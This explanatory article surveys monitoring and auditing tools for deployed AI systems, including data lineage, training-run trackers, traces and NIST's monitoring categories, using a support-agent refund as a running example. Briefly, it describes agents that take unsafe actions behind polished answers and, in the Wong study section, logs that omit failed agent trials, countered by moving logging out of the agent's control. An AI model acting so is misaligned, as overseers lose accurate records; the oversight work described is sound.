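# Monitoring and auditing tools for deployed AI systems: what each kind records and what it misses

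## What do monitoring and auditing tools for AI systems do?

Monitoring and auditing tools for AI systems record what goes into a system, how its makers built it and what it does once people use it. Organisations rely on these records to find faults and to show customers or regulators that a system meets a standard. Tests before release cannot do this alone. Developers run most such tests in controlled settings, and an AI system may respond differently to the same input on different occasions, as Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

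A deployed AI system includes a model (the trained component that turns an input into an output), the operator's instructions to the model, the data sources it draws on, the tools it can call and the software that connects these parts to users. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, reviewed 94 sources on systems in real use and divided such systems into five layers. The preprocessing layer prepares incoming data, and the inference layer runs the model on it to produce an output. An agentic layer, which only some systems have, plans steps and selects tools. Serving infrastructure supplies the computing, storage and network connections. In the application and business layer, people or other programs act on the output. A fault can start in one layer and become visible only in another, so a tool that monitors only the model may show a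 symptom without its cause.

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent for customer support. An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out steps towards a goal by calling tools. The shop's agent reads a complaint, looks up the order, refunds 480 euros and emails the customer. The last three steps are tool calls, which are structured requests from the model that make outside software read, pay or send something.

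Someone who has to oversee the agent might ask several things about that refund:

- Which data and which version of the model were involved?
- What did the agent do, and in what order?
- Was the result correct?
- Did the agent have permission to pay out the money?
- Who is answerable for the payment?
- Whom, if anyone, did it harm?

Software can record much of the answer to the first two questions as the work happens. Checking whether the work was correct requires comparing it with something else, such as the price on the original order. Whether the agent had permission depends on what someone at the shop had already allowed it to do. The questions about responsibility and harm involve people who may never use the software.

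### Events, logs, monitoring and audits

Most of these records are made up of events. *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide*, a NIST draft (Scarfone and Souppaya, 2023), defines an event as "an observable occurrence in a computing asset" and a log as a record of events, with one entry for each. An entry usually gives a time, an actor, an action, an object and an outcome. For example, it might record that the support agent issued a refund on a certain order at 2 p.m. and that the payment succeeded. A NIST security control, reproduced on Tarleton State University's *AU-3* page, requires entries to establish the type of event, its time, place, source and outcome, and the identity of anyone or anything involved. It does not list the authority under which the actor acted, which is one reason an ordinary log can describe a payment fully without showing whether the agent was allowed to make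 it.

Monitoring is repeated measurement of a system while it is in use. Rao and colleagues use the word for any measurement after release, including field studies. Naveed and colleagues base it on data that the running system produces and split the work into six stages: define, observe, detect, notify, analyse and respond. They found that software does most of the detecting and alerting, while people still do much of the work of choosing what to measure and finding out why an alert went off.

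An audit examines a system and its records against a standard, and is done by someone independent of those who built it. NIST's glossary entry *audit* similarly requires a "systematic, independent and documented process", but it also covers internal audits, which an organisation conducts on itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) goes further for the most capable systems and calls for outside experts, with access to non-public information, to verify a developer's safety and security claims.

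Sources disagree about how audits differ from monitoring. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) distinguishes them by timing, since monitors run continuously and audits mostly look back over past behaviour. But Brundage and colleagues want audits to include continuous automated monitoring, because a change to the system can make a finding misleading within days or weeks. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, treat auditing itself as statistical monitoring of whether a system breaks set constraints. Participants in NIST's workshops asked what the difference was, and Rao and colleagues list this as an open question. Independence and a stated standard separate the two better than timing does. For example, a shop that watches its daily refund total is monitoring, whereas an outsider who checks a month of refunds against the shop's written policy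 is auditing, even if a program performs the check every night. Auditors also need their own tools, and Ojewale and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, call for investment in them.

### Five kinds of tool

The tools fall into five kinds, which follow the path from data through training to use.

Data lineage tools record where data came from, what people or programs did to it, and where it went. For the refund, they could record the source of the order data and the origin of the examples used to train the model.

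Training-run trackers record the settings, code, measurements and files of each attempt to train a model. Practitioners interviewed for *It Comes in Notebooks* (2026) added one such tracker, Weights & Biases, to their automated pipelines because their results were otherwise scattered across code cells and file versions.

Behaviour monitoring tracks a deployed system's inputs, outputs and actions to find failures or changes. For agents, much of this data comes from traces. A trace is a linked record of the steps that one request set off, and each timed step is called a span.

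Output validation checks an output against explicit rules before anyone uses it. A rule for the support agent might reject any refund larger than the price of the order.

Content filters are classifiers that label or block text or images in prohibited categories, such as threats in a customer's message or abuse in the agent's reply.

Validators and filters can sit in the path of a request and stop it. Lineage tools and trackers make records, and behaviour monitors often run beside the system. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of 44 studies, notes that separate components can check incoming data without slowing the model's predictions. But such a monitor may flag the 480 euros after the money has left the account. Naik, Saroj and colleagues (2026) likewise point out in *Traccia* that logging alone enforces no policy. They are describing their own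 company's product, which is meant to fill this gap, but the point doesn't depend on the product.

### From software operations to agents

Monitoring is older than modern AI. Operators of ordinary software measure how quickly it responds, how often it fails and whether it is available. By 2008, according to Rao and colleagues, software developers were converging on DevOps (development operations), which builds automated testing and monitoring into software delivery. MLOps (machine-learning operations) later extended this approach to trained models.

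Naveed and colleagues explain that a machine-learning system can stay available and return technically valid responses, with no error message, while its predictions get worse. The older measurements are not enough to detect this, so MLOps tools also examine the data. They compare incoming data with a reference set, often the training data, and look for drift, a change over time in the inputs or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs.

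Language models brought another difficulty because their output is open-ended text, often with no single correct answer to compare it with. The practice that developed around them is called LLMOps, after "large language model", and *Mind the Metrics* (2025) describes it as an adaptation of MLOps. Many LLMOps tools use a second language model to grade the output of the first. AgentOps, the newest of these labels, covers systems that take several steps. These systems can give a satisfactory final answer even after making invalid tool calls or taking an unsafe action. For example, the agent could send the shop's customer a polite and accurate email about a refund it had paid twice.

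*Agent System Operations* (2026) finds that most tools for observing agents still collect metrics, logs and traces, and add functions such as evaluation and experiment tracking. Products have also moved from one kind of work to another. Naik and colleagues class MLflow with the trackers of training settings and model files, while *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) lists it as a platform for tracing, evaluating and monitoring language-model and agent applications. A single product may thus contain several of the five kinds of tool, so knowing which product an organisation bought does not reliably tell you what the organisation records.

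Naveed and colleagues catalogued 60 tools and found none that covers all five layers of a system, though five commercial products, including Dynatrace and New Relic, cover four. These counts depend heavily on what sellers publish about their products, since 39 of the 94 sources are tool websites. There is even less evidence that the tools work. Of the 78 sources that present a tool or an approach, 45 report no formal evaluation and only nine report an evaluation in live use.

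### The six purposes in NIST AI 800-4

NIST AI 800-4 (Rao and colleagues, March 2026) attempts to give this field a common vocabulary. Rao and colleagues work or worked at NIST, most of them in its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They began with 23 papers, a set that later grew to 87, and then held three online workshops in April and May 2025: one for 33 federal specialists, one for 26 invited outsiders and one with 157 attendees. The acknowledgements put the number of outside experts at about 200. (An appendix gives a total of over 250 participants, more than the three workshop counts add up to.) Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme, and the team sorted excerpts from the papers under the same headings.

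The result was six categories of monitoring, each with a guiding question. The right-hand column below applies them to the refund.

| Category | Question in NIST AI 800-4 | Applied to the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Does the agent still find the right order and amount? |
| Operational | Does the system maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Do the order database and the payment service respond in time? |
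| Human factors | Is the system transparent to humans and high quality? | Can the customer understand the email and tell what wrote it? |
| Security | Is the system secure against attacks and misuse? | Can a fabricated complaint extract money? |
| Compliance | Does the system adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | Does the refund follow consumer law? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Do some groups of customers get refunds less often than others? |

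The categories are largely a working arrangement, and Rao and colleagues acknowledge some overlap between them. The team wrote the first draft by combining its own scheme with suggestions from three language models, after telling the models that approximately six categories should be sufficient. Attendees at the large workshop then devised their own categories before seeing NIST's, and the team revised its list in response to their comments. The team's literature search stopped in June 2025, before the release of some current tools for examining agent traces, such as AgentRx (2026).

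The six categories are purposes for measuring something, which is why Vadlamani and colleagues could adopt them as audit targets with little change. The five kinds of tool are instruments, and they do not match the purposes one to one. A trace of the refund can help with functionality, because it shows which order the agent opened, and with operations, because it shows how long the payment took. It can also help a security team that suspects a fraudulent complaint. Compliance may require lineage records for the customer's data, a trace of the payment and a validation rule on the amount. An organisation that reports doing "security monitoring" has therefore stated its purpose but not what it records.

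### What a tool could record, what it does record and what follows

Descriptions of these tools often do not distinguish between what a tool could record, what it records by default, and what someone may infer from the record.

What a tool can record depends on where it runs. Software at the shop can record every request the agent sends, but if the shop rents its model from another company, that software can't recover the individual items in the model's training data. *Governance-as-Code* (2026), a scheme for checking compliance with the European Union's AI Act, accounts for this limit by having the deployer verify that the model's supplier has provided a summary of the training data, instead of requiring the individual items.

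The default record is what the tool writes under its ordinary settings, and it is usually smaller. Many tools follow OpenTelemetry, a shared standard for such records. According to *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026), the standard's conventions for generative AI record each agent invocation, model call and tool call as a span, and the duration and amount of text processed as metrics. The refund would leave one span for the agent's run, one for each model call and three for the tool calls.

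In practice, some of this may be missing. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) warns that operators keep only a sample of traces, that some components produce no records, and that the link between steps can break when a request passes between services. The five agents in *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* each write a separate log, so anyone following a request across them has to join the logs first. Practitioners in *It Comes in Notebooks* also reported that privacy and security requirements sometimes make it infeasible to monitor predictions or keep an audit trail.

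Inference is the step from the record to a conclusion, and it needs its own justification. Naveed and colleagues write that observation "is not itself a judgement". A monitor can show that a model's predictions have shifted since last month without showing that they have become less accurate. Similarly, a span that marks the payment call as successful is good evidence that the payment service accepted a request for 480 euros, but no evidence that the goods were faulty. Only the order record can show whether the amount was right.

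Gaps in a record should be interpreted with the same care. The absence of a refund span is strong evidence that the agent paid no refund if the shop keeps every trace and all its services produce spans, but it is very weak evidence if the shop keeps only one trace in ten.

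## What do data lineage tools record about where data came from?

Data lineage tools help identify the data involved in the 480-euro refund. Those data include the complaint and the order that the agent read, and perhaps thousands of old support tickets that the shop used to train the model. Lineage tools mostly store descriptions of data rather than the data themselves. These descriptions form a graph that links each table, file or dataset to its sources.

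### The W3C PROV model

*PROV-DM* (2013), published by the web standards body W3C, provides a general vocabulary for such records. It describes provenance, meaning the history of a thing, in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a table or a printed book. An activity takes place over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's actions. It can be a person, an organisation or running software, so both the shop and its AI agent would qualify.

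Seven core relations connect them. The examples below come from a job that cleans the shop's support tickets.

| Relation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Used | An activity began to use an entity | The cleaning job read the raw tickets |
| WasGeneratedBy | An activity finished producing an entity | The cleaning job wrote the clean tickets |
| WasInformedBy | One activity used something that another produced | A training job used the cleaning job's output |
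| WasDerivedFrom | One entity resulted from changing or building on another | The clean tickets came from the raw tickets |
| WasAttributedTo | An agent bears responsibility for an entity | The data team answers for the clean tickets |
| WasAssociatedWith | An agent had a role in an activity | The data team ran the cleaning job |
| ActedOnBehalfOf | One agent acted for another, which keeps some responsibility | The data team acted for the shop |

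The relations have past-tense names because they describe what happened, not what may happen. In its basic form, each relation links only two things, so an ActedOnBehalfOf record could show that the support agent acted for the shop but would not include a limit on the amount.

Derivation is the hardest relation to establish. An activity can use one entity and produce another without the second being derived from the first. W3C gives the example of an artist who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The artist used the paint and produced the painting, but the painting does not derive from that paint. PROV does not specify how to determine whether a derivation took place.

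### One lineage event in OpenLineage

OpenLineage is an open specification for collecting lineage from data pipelines while they run. Its *Object Model* has three basic parts. A job is a defined piece of work, such as a nightly script that cleans tickets. A run is one occurrence of that job, with its own identifier. A dataset is a discrete collection of data, usually a table if the data are in a database.

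Software sends an event when something important happens to a run, most often when it starts (START) or finishes (COMPLETE). A COMPLETE event for the ticket job could look like this, with some technical fields left out:

```json
{
  "eventType": "COMPLETE",
  "eventTime": "2026-11-03T02:04:10Z",
  "run": { "runId": "3f5a9c1e-6f0b-4d53-9a77-0c2b8e41d6aa" },
  "job": { "namespace": "shop", "name": "clean_support_tickets" },
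  "inputs": [{
    "namespace": "postgres://shop-db",
    "name": "support.raw_tickets",
    "inputFacets": { "dataQualityMetrics": { "rowCount": 43900 } }
  }],
  "outputs": [{
    "namespace": "postgres://shop-db",
    "name": "support.clean_tickets",
    "outputFacets": { "outputStatistics": { "rowCount": 41200 } }
  }]
}
```

The event shows that one run of the job read the raw tickets, wrote the clean ones and finished just after two in the morning. The output has 2,700 fewer rows than the input, but the event does not show which tickets are missing or whether the script should have dropped them.

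The row counts are in facets, which are optional pieces of metadata attached to a job, a run or a dataset. OpenLineage's *Understanding and Using Facets* lists standard facets for the job's source code, its owners, the error message of a failed run, the columns of a table and the results of data tests. Projects can also define their own. A new facet completely replaces any earlier one with the same name on the same job, run or dataset, so anyone who may need the old value has to keep the original events.

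A single event can also be incomplete by design, because later events add to earlier ones. In one pair from OpenLineage's *Example Lineage Events*, the START event lists the table of taxes that a job reads, and the COMPLETE event an hour later lists only the table of unpaid taxes that it wrote. The receiving software has to match the two events by run identifier to recover both the job's input and its output.

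The software also matches dataset names to link many events into a graph. Suppose a second job reads `support.clean_tickets` and a table of past refund decisions, then writes a file of training examples. The first job reported `support.clean_tickets` as its output under the same namespace and name, so the software can join the two jobs at that table. Someone who finds a strange training example can then trace it back to the raw tickets. If the second job reports the table under another name, the graph lacks that link even though the data flowed normally. A dataset's name also stays the same when its contents change, so an investigator needs the run times or a version facet to find out which night's tickets went into the training file. The version facet is available only if the data store keeps versions.

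### Which input fed which output?

Many jobs read several datasets and write several others. An event that only lists these datasets doesn't show which inputs were used to produce which outputs. OpenLineage's *Lineage Job Facet* gives the example of a job that reads customers and orders and independently writes a customer summary and an order summary. The only two real connections are from customers to the customer summary and from orders to the order summary. Software that treats every input as a source of every output will draw four connections, and with ten inputs and ten outputs it would draw a hundred.

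If a customer asks the shop to delete their data, a false connection in the graph may lead staff to search an order summary that never contained customer records. Staff may also stop trusting the graph.

The newer lineage facet deals with this by listing each output separately, with only the inputs that fed it. When the facet is present, software that reads the event should not infer further connections from the event's general lists of inputs and outputs. The facet can also describe individual fields, and it can link two jobs directly when no tracked dataset lies between them. When attached to a run, it describes the data flow observed during that run, but in an event about the job itself, it gives the job's declared lineage, which is closer to a statement of design. In both cases, the software that sends the event has to work out the real connections, and the facet does not check that they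 are right.

### Tables, columns and single records

Lineage can be recorded at several levels of detail. *Relational Database Data Lineage Ontology* (Dutkiewicz, Misiorek and Wrembel, 2026) defines separate relations for tables, columns, rows and individual values. Table lineage shows that the training file came from the clean tickets. Column lineage might show that the file's "amount" column came from the order price rather than from the sum the customer asked for. OpenLineage has a standard facet for column lineage. Row lineage would identify the ticket behind a particular training example.

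Belhajjame, Mezrioui and Zhao (2025), in *In-Memory Indexing and Querying of Provenance in Data Preparation Pipelines*, describe a compact way to record row lineage. Their system represents the lineage of each step as an array of zeros and ones. If a step combines two tables, the entry T(o, i, j) is 1 when output row o came from row i of the first table and row j of the second, and 0 otherwise. In their example, joining a table of four people to a table of two names by ID number gives two output rows. The first combines row 2 of the people table with row 1 of the names table, and the second combines row 4 with row 2. So T(1, 2, 1) and T(2, 4, 2) are 1, and the other fourteen entries are 0. The system needs to store only the positions of the ones.

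A step that removes rows has a simpler array, with one column for each input row. A column of zeros marks a row the step dropped, so such an array for the ticket job would identify the 2,700 missing tickets.

Software can build these arrays by comparing a step's input with its output, or by tagging the rows before the step and tracking the tags through it. Comparison interferes less with the pipeline, but Belhajjame and colleagues found it slow for joins on large datasets. They therefore compare row numbers where a step preserves them, as filtering does, and use tags for joins. They designed the system to work in memory while people are still developing a pipeline, so a later auditor will find row lineage only if someone saved it.

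### Training sets and retrieved documents

People who train language models often start from datasets that others have published, and those datasets are usually built from earlier ones. In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) tried to reconstruct this history for post-training data, which is used to refine a model after its initial training on general text. They chose 83 influential text datasets based on downloads, likes and citations. A group of AI agents read the documentation, papers and blog posts for each dataset, identified its sources, and then did the same for each source. For each link, the agents recorded the supporting evidence and a confidence level. The system discarded links to sources newer than the dataset, and people reviewed the doubtful cases.

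Tracing the ancestry of the 83 datasets produced a graph of 430 datasets and 971 links. Mathematics datasets had the deepest ancestry, with an average depth of 2.92, compared with 1.05 for general datasets. This is because their makers keep rewriting and extending a few well-known collections.

In 17 of the 83 datasets, more than 1% of the content was redundant because the same source had entered by more than one route. The highest figure was 46.48%, for open-instruct-v1. Li and colleagues counted only exact copies, so these figures leave out reworded duplicates.

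*Tracing the Roots* also found that 19 datasets contained questions from benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models. One of these, Caco-1.3M, had inherited 37.95% of the Omni-MATH benchmark from two other datasets. Several people who worked on the paper had also helped make Caco-1.3M, which suggests this can easily happen even to people interested in lineage. A model trained on such data may score well on the benchmark partly because it has already seen the questions, and a shop choosing a model by its score would not know this.

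The study mostly recovered information that was scattered rather than secret. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't find a source that a dataset's makers forgot to mention or chose to conceal. Once a dataset has been used to train a model, training-run trackers such as MLflow are the tools for linking that training run to the model in service.

An agent may also retrieve documents, such as the shop's refund policy, while it works. A job would typically split the policy into passages and store them in a search index. A lineage event for that job could show whether the index holds the March or June version. It wouldn't show which passage the agent retrieved for a particular complaint, because that happens later, during the request. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) proposes a "decision–action lineage" that would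 extend lineage to the agent's action. But a record that the agent retrieved a passage still wouldn't show whether the passage affected the refund.

### What developers disclose about training data

Organisations that rent a model depend on what its developer tells them about its data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness, 20 of which concern how the company acquired and processed its data and what the data contain. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025, when IBM scored 95 and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about, and no company adequately reported how far its training data overlapped with the tests it used.

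Some of the fall may be due to changes in the index, which used new indicators and covered a different set of companies. But all six companies whose changes Wan and colleagues list scored lower, with drops ranging from 2 points for Amazon to 37 for Mistral. Some companies also stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before, which changes in the index can't explain.

In the European Union, Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls the official template a "common minimal baseline". The template covers public and private datasets, crawled websites, user data and synthetic data. The requirement has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the EU's AI Office has been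 able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Compliance started slowly. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider. By early December, the AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, had found 80 for its tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*. The lab also listed 46 models that appeared to need a summary but had none, though it describes that analysis as preliminary.

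The tracker grades each summary for transparency and usefulness under the group's own scheme. Summaries from small open projects such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative received the highest grades. The summary for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and the one for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 got a C and a D+.

AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that, in August, most providers said they had used Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, without saying which version. An outsider who knew the version could check whether a given page was in the archive. No provider listed the specific websites it had crawled itself, although the template asks for domains.

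The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that they cover copyright as well as security. Even a complete summary would describe sources in general terms, because the Act means it to be comprehensive in scope instead of technically detailed. Nobody could use it to trace a single record.

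### Missing steps and invalid permissions

Lineage software records only the steps that send it events. If an employee exports the clean tickets to a spreadsheet, deletes the angriest ones by hand and uploads the result, no job runs, so no event is sent. The graph will show the spreadsheet as an original source. Dutkiewicz and colleagues call such gaps "broken lineage" and attribute them to complex transformations, temporary objects and undocumented pipelines.

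Researchers have tried to fill gaps in lineage records by predicting the missing links. In their experiments, they hid known links in a sample database and trained a neural network to guess them from the structure of the tables. A richer description of the database improved the guesses. A predicted link can help an investigator decide where to look, but it is weak evidence that the data took that route.

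Even a complete graph would not establish whether the shop had permission to use the data. The shop could add a facet with the name of a licence or the date a customer gave consent. But the licence's validity depends on whether the person who granted it held the rights, and the consent's on what the customer had been told and whether they later withdrew it, all of which lies outside the pipeline. AI Accountability Lab found that providers rarely explain how they keep up with people's requests about their data, or what they do when a public dataset they used is taken down. Once someone has established that a source was unlawful, the graph can list the recorded datasets that descend from it.

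### Which training data caused an output?

Lineage can show that a certain ticket was among the training examples, but not whether it made the model more likely to approve the 480-euro refund. Training-data attribution is an attempt to measure that kind of influence.

The most direct method is to train the model again without the ticket and compare the two models' responses. Doing this for every example would mean thousands or millions of training runs, so researchers use approximations. A common one, the influence function, estimates the effect of a training example z on an output y as

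influence(z, y) ≈ ∇L(y)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the model's error, which is low when the model assigns a text high probability. The gradient ∇L shows how the error responds to small changes in the model's weights, its internal numbers. H describes how the total training error curves around the final weights, and its inverse adjusts for directions in which the weights can change with little effect on that error. If the result is positive, counting z more heavily in training would have made y more likely. Li and colleagues also cite methods that simulate training runs to estimate what individual examples contributed.

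These estimates have serious limits. The formula assumes small changes around a settled solution, but large models often stop training before they reach one, and H is so large that researchers have to simplify it. The estimates can also miss the influence of duplicates. If a hundred tickets all teach the model to refund faulty headphones, removing any one changes almost nothing, so each may score near zero even though together they decided the outcome. Li and colleagues found so much redundancy in some published datasets that this could be common.

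Text matching is a simpler method that indexes the training texts and searches them for runs of words that also appear in the output. A long, unusual match is good evidence that the passage was in the training data, and some evidence that the model memorised it. A match on a stock apology that occurs in thousands of tickets proves very little. Finding no match also proves little, because the model may have learned from a paraphrase or a translation. Li and colleagues note that matching by content becomes fragile once someone has rewritten the data. Tools that compare numerical representations of meaning can catch some paraphrases, but they also return passages that are only about the same subject.

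Influence functions require the model's weights and training data, and text matching requires the training data. A shop that rents its model usually has neither the weights nor the data. It can still test whether the documents its agent retrieved affected a decision, though not whether the training data did. To test the refund policy, the shop can switch off the payment tool, so that no money is sent, and run the same complaint many times with and without the policy. If the agent approves the refund much less often without it, the policy probably affected the decision.

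## What do training-run trackers record about how a model was made?

In the shop's case, the lineage graph ends at a file of training examples. Training-run trackers record each attempt to turn such a file into a model. MLflow, an open-source tracker, organises its records by run (one execution of some training code) and groups the runs for a task into an experiment. Each run can have parameters (settings such as the number of passes through the data), metrics (measurements that may change during training) and artifacts (output files such as model weights). Weights & Biases, a commercial service, keeps a similar record.

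### From a loss curve to a registered model

Suppose the shop takes a language model with published weights and fine-tunes it, which means training it further on the shop's own examples. The file holds 12,800 examples and the training code processes 32 at a time, so one pass through the file takes 400 steps. The engineer plans four passes and logs that number as a parameter, along with the name of the original model and the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights.

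During the run, the code logs the loss, a measure of the model's error. After each pass it saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights at that moment, and tests it on 1,000 tickets that the engineer held back from training.

| Step | Loss on training examples | Loss on held-back tickets | Correct refund decisions on held-back tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1.10 | 1.15 | 84% |
| 800 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 89% |
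| 1,200 | 0.61 | 0.97 | 91% |
| 1,600 | 0.43 | 1.06 | 92% |

The training loss falls throughout, but the loss on the held-back tickets rises after step 1,200. This usually means the model has begun to learn details of its training examples that don't carry over to new ones. The engineer chooses the checkpoint from step 1,200.

MLflow gives each checkpoint its own identifier and can link a measurement to both the checkpoint and the dataset used to test it. Engineers can then rank the checkpoints by any metric they logged.

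She then adds the model she chose to the model registry, a catalogue of models that are candidates for use. MLflow's registry assigns the next version number, say 7, and links the version to the run that produced it. People can add a description and tags such as "validation_status: approved", and can give a version an alias, a movable name such as "champion". If version 7 has that alias, software that loads the champion gets version 7 until someone moves the alias to another version.

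Someone investigating the 480-euro refund could follow these links from version 7 to the run, its settings and its training file. But the registry also accepts models made outside tracked runs. Databricks' *Model Alias*, a reference page for one hosted version of the registry, lists a run identifier only for model files that came from a tracked run.

### Automatic and manual logging

A single line of code turns on automatic logging in MLflow. For the libraries it supports, MLflow then records many settings, a preselected group of metrics and usually the finished model. With PyTorch, a library widely used to train language models, automatic logging works only for code that uses an add-on called PyTorch Lightning, so engineers who write their own PyTorch training loops have to log these values themselves. Even with Lightning, MLflow omits settings that the engineer left at their default values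 when calling the training function. If the training uses several optimisers (the algorithms that adjust the weights), it logs the settings of only the first.

Weights & Biases automatically records processor use, network activity and whatever the program prints to the screen, but engineers have to log settings, datasets and metrics explicitly. According to its documentation, they also have to turn on "code saving" to record the list of installed software packages and the commit, which identifies a saved version of the code. However, *Reproducing W&B Runs*, a guide from Harvard's Kempner Institute, says that the tool records the commit automatically and that only saving a copy of the code is optional. An organisation that relies on the commit should therefore check that it is recorded on a real run.

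The guide also recommends logging the random seed, the number that determines the "random" choices made during training. Repeating a run with the same seed reduces variation, but some operations on graphics processors still give slightly different results. Even with a complete record, someone may therefore be able to reproduce only a similar model.

### Incompatible formats and Neptune's deleted records

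MLflow lets engineers name their own metrics. *A GitOps-Driven Annotation Catalog for Fully Automatic Railway Operations* (2026) warns that this can lead to "logging chaos", where one run records "accuracy" and another records "acc". A search for runs with accuracy above 90% would then miss the second run.

Moving records between tools is even harder. In *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems*, Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore (2025) criticise trackers for using proprietary formats, which make it difficult to combine or share records. MLflow's format is less of a barrier than they suggest, because its code is open and a converter they mention, MLflow2PROV, turns its records into the W3C's PROV vocabulary.

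Customers of the tracking company Neptune had to move their records at short notice after OpenAI agreed to buy the company. Neptune's founder announced the deal on 3 December 2025 in *We are joining OpenAI* (Niedźwiedź, 2025). Neptune had said on its website that more than 60,000 AI researchers had adopted its software (SiliconANGLE, 2025). It gave customers of its hosted service about three months to export their data, published guides for moving to other trackers, and warned that exports "can take days to weeks" (Neptune, 2025).

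Neptune's service closed on 6 March 2026. According to its *Service shutdown overview*, the company permanently deleted all the data it still held, including runs, metrics, models and uploaded files. Neptune had said it would not transfer customer content to OpenAI. Customers who ran the software on their own servers negotiated separate arrangements. A hosted customer who had no other copy could now be using a model whose training record no longer exists.

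### Data preparation and yProv4ML

Before training, the shop's engineer may have removed very short tickets, replaced customers' names and left out the country field. These choices affect what the model can learn. Vonderhaar, Couder and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance*, found that MLflow, Weights & Biases and three similar tools can track versions of datasets and models but were not built to record preprocessing steps or feature selection, the choice of which information the model receives. Engineers can still enter these choices as free text or extra parameters, but the tracker doesn't record them as steps between two versions of the data. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) also finds that scientific projects need another layer of records to connect inputs, transformations and models.

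The Python library yProv4ML writes a training run's parameters, metrics and artifacts, along with its software environment, to a file in the PROV format, and can draw them as a graph. Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore (2025) modelled its commands on MLflow's so that engineers would need to change little of their code. The newer version distinguishes a run's inputs from its outputs. It can also store long series of measurements separately, which reduced one record from 39.82 MB to 2.74 MB.

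Vonderhaar and colleagues tested the approach on a small regression model, which fits a straight line to data. They used yProv4ML to save the datasets and the preparation steps, which were removing empty entries and rescaling the input. They then repeated those steps in a spreadsheet and got the same line, which shows that the record was complete enough to reproduce a very simple model. A language model is too large to check in a spreadsheet, and its training may not repeat exactly even on the original hardware.

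yProv4ML also depends on the engineer. In its own sample code, she has to log the dataset transformation by hand, and a step she leaves out will be missing from the graph. Padovani and colleagues planned to capture the commands typed while preparing an experiment, but in 2025 they described rerunning an experiment from its provenance file as "not yet achievable".

### Missing runs and unexplained choices

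A tracker's records can be accurate and still give a misleading history if some runs were never tracked. If the engineer tried forty combinations of settings but turned tracking on only for the last few, the 91% in the registry would look like the result of a short search. It would actually be the best of forty scores on the same 1,000 tickets, and therefore partly due to luck.

Wong (2026), in *Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation*, measured how much a selective log can lose when AI agents run the experiments. In one comparison, a program that logged only successes left no record of 43 of the 50 trials. In another set, all 120 trials failed, so a log of successes would have been empty.

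Wong's alternative takes the log out of the agent's control. The agent proposes one change to the training code, and separate software checks that the change affects only permitted files. This software writes a marker before the trial starts, so a crash leaves evidence, and adds one entry to the log whatever the outcome. It keeps the change only if the chosen metric improves. All 1,445 trials in the study had complete records, although Wong notes that the design guarantees this. A trial run outside the system would still leave no entry.

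The entries also contain the agent's stated reason for each change and the decision to keep or discard it. Ordinary trackers seldom record such reasons. MLflow has a field for notes about a run, but it is empty by default. In the shop's run, step 1,600 had the highest share of correct decisions and step 1,200 had the lowest loss on held-back tickets. The engineer may have chosen step 1,200 for its lower loss, or because she noticed that the later checkpoint approved too many large refunds. The metrics don't show which reason she had. A written reason is better evidence, but it is still the engineer's or agent's own account.

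### Is the registered model the one in service?

The alias "champion" may point to version 7 today and version 6 tomorrow, so a log that records only "champion" doesn't identify the model that handled the refund. Moving the alias also may not change the running system immediately, because a server that loaded version 6 when it started could keep using it until someone restarts it.

Traces have a similar weakness. In Databricks' *Track versions of Git-based applications with MLflow*, the application sets its version name, and MLflow links its traces to that name. If the name is new, MLflow creates a new entry. If an engineer updates the model but forgets to change the name, the traces will point to the old version.

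A file hash provides a stronger check. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, and changing even one bit of the file almost certainly changes the string. The shop can store the hash of version 7 in the registry, then have the server hash the file it loads and write the result into every trace. If the two match, the server loaded the registered file. A mismatch needs investigation but doesn't prove wrongdoing, because engineers often convert weights to less precise numbers to save memory, which changes the hash.

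Weights & Biases can also record the location and checksum (a kind of hash) of a large dataset instead of copying it, as the Kempner Institute's guide explains. The checksum can later show that the data changed, but it can't be used to restore the original.

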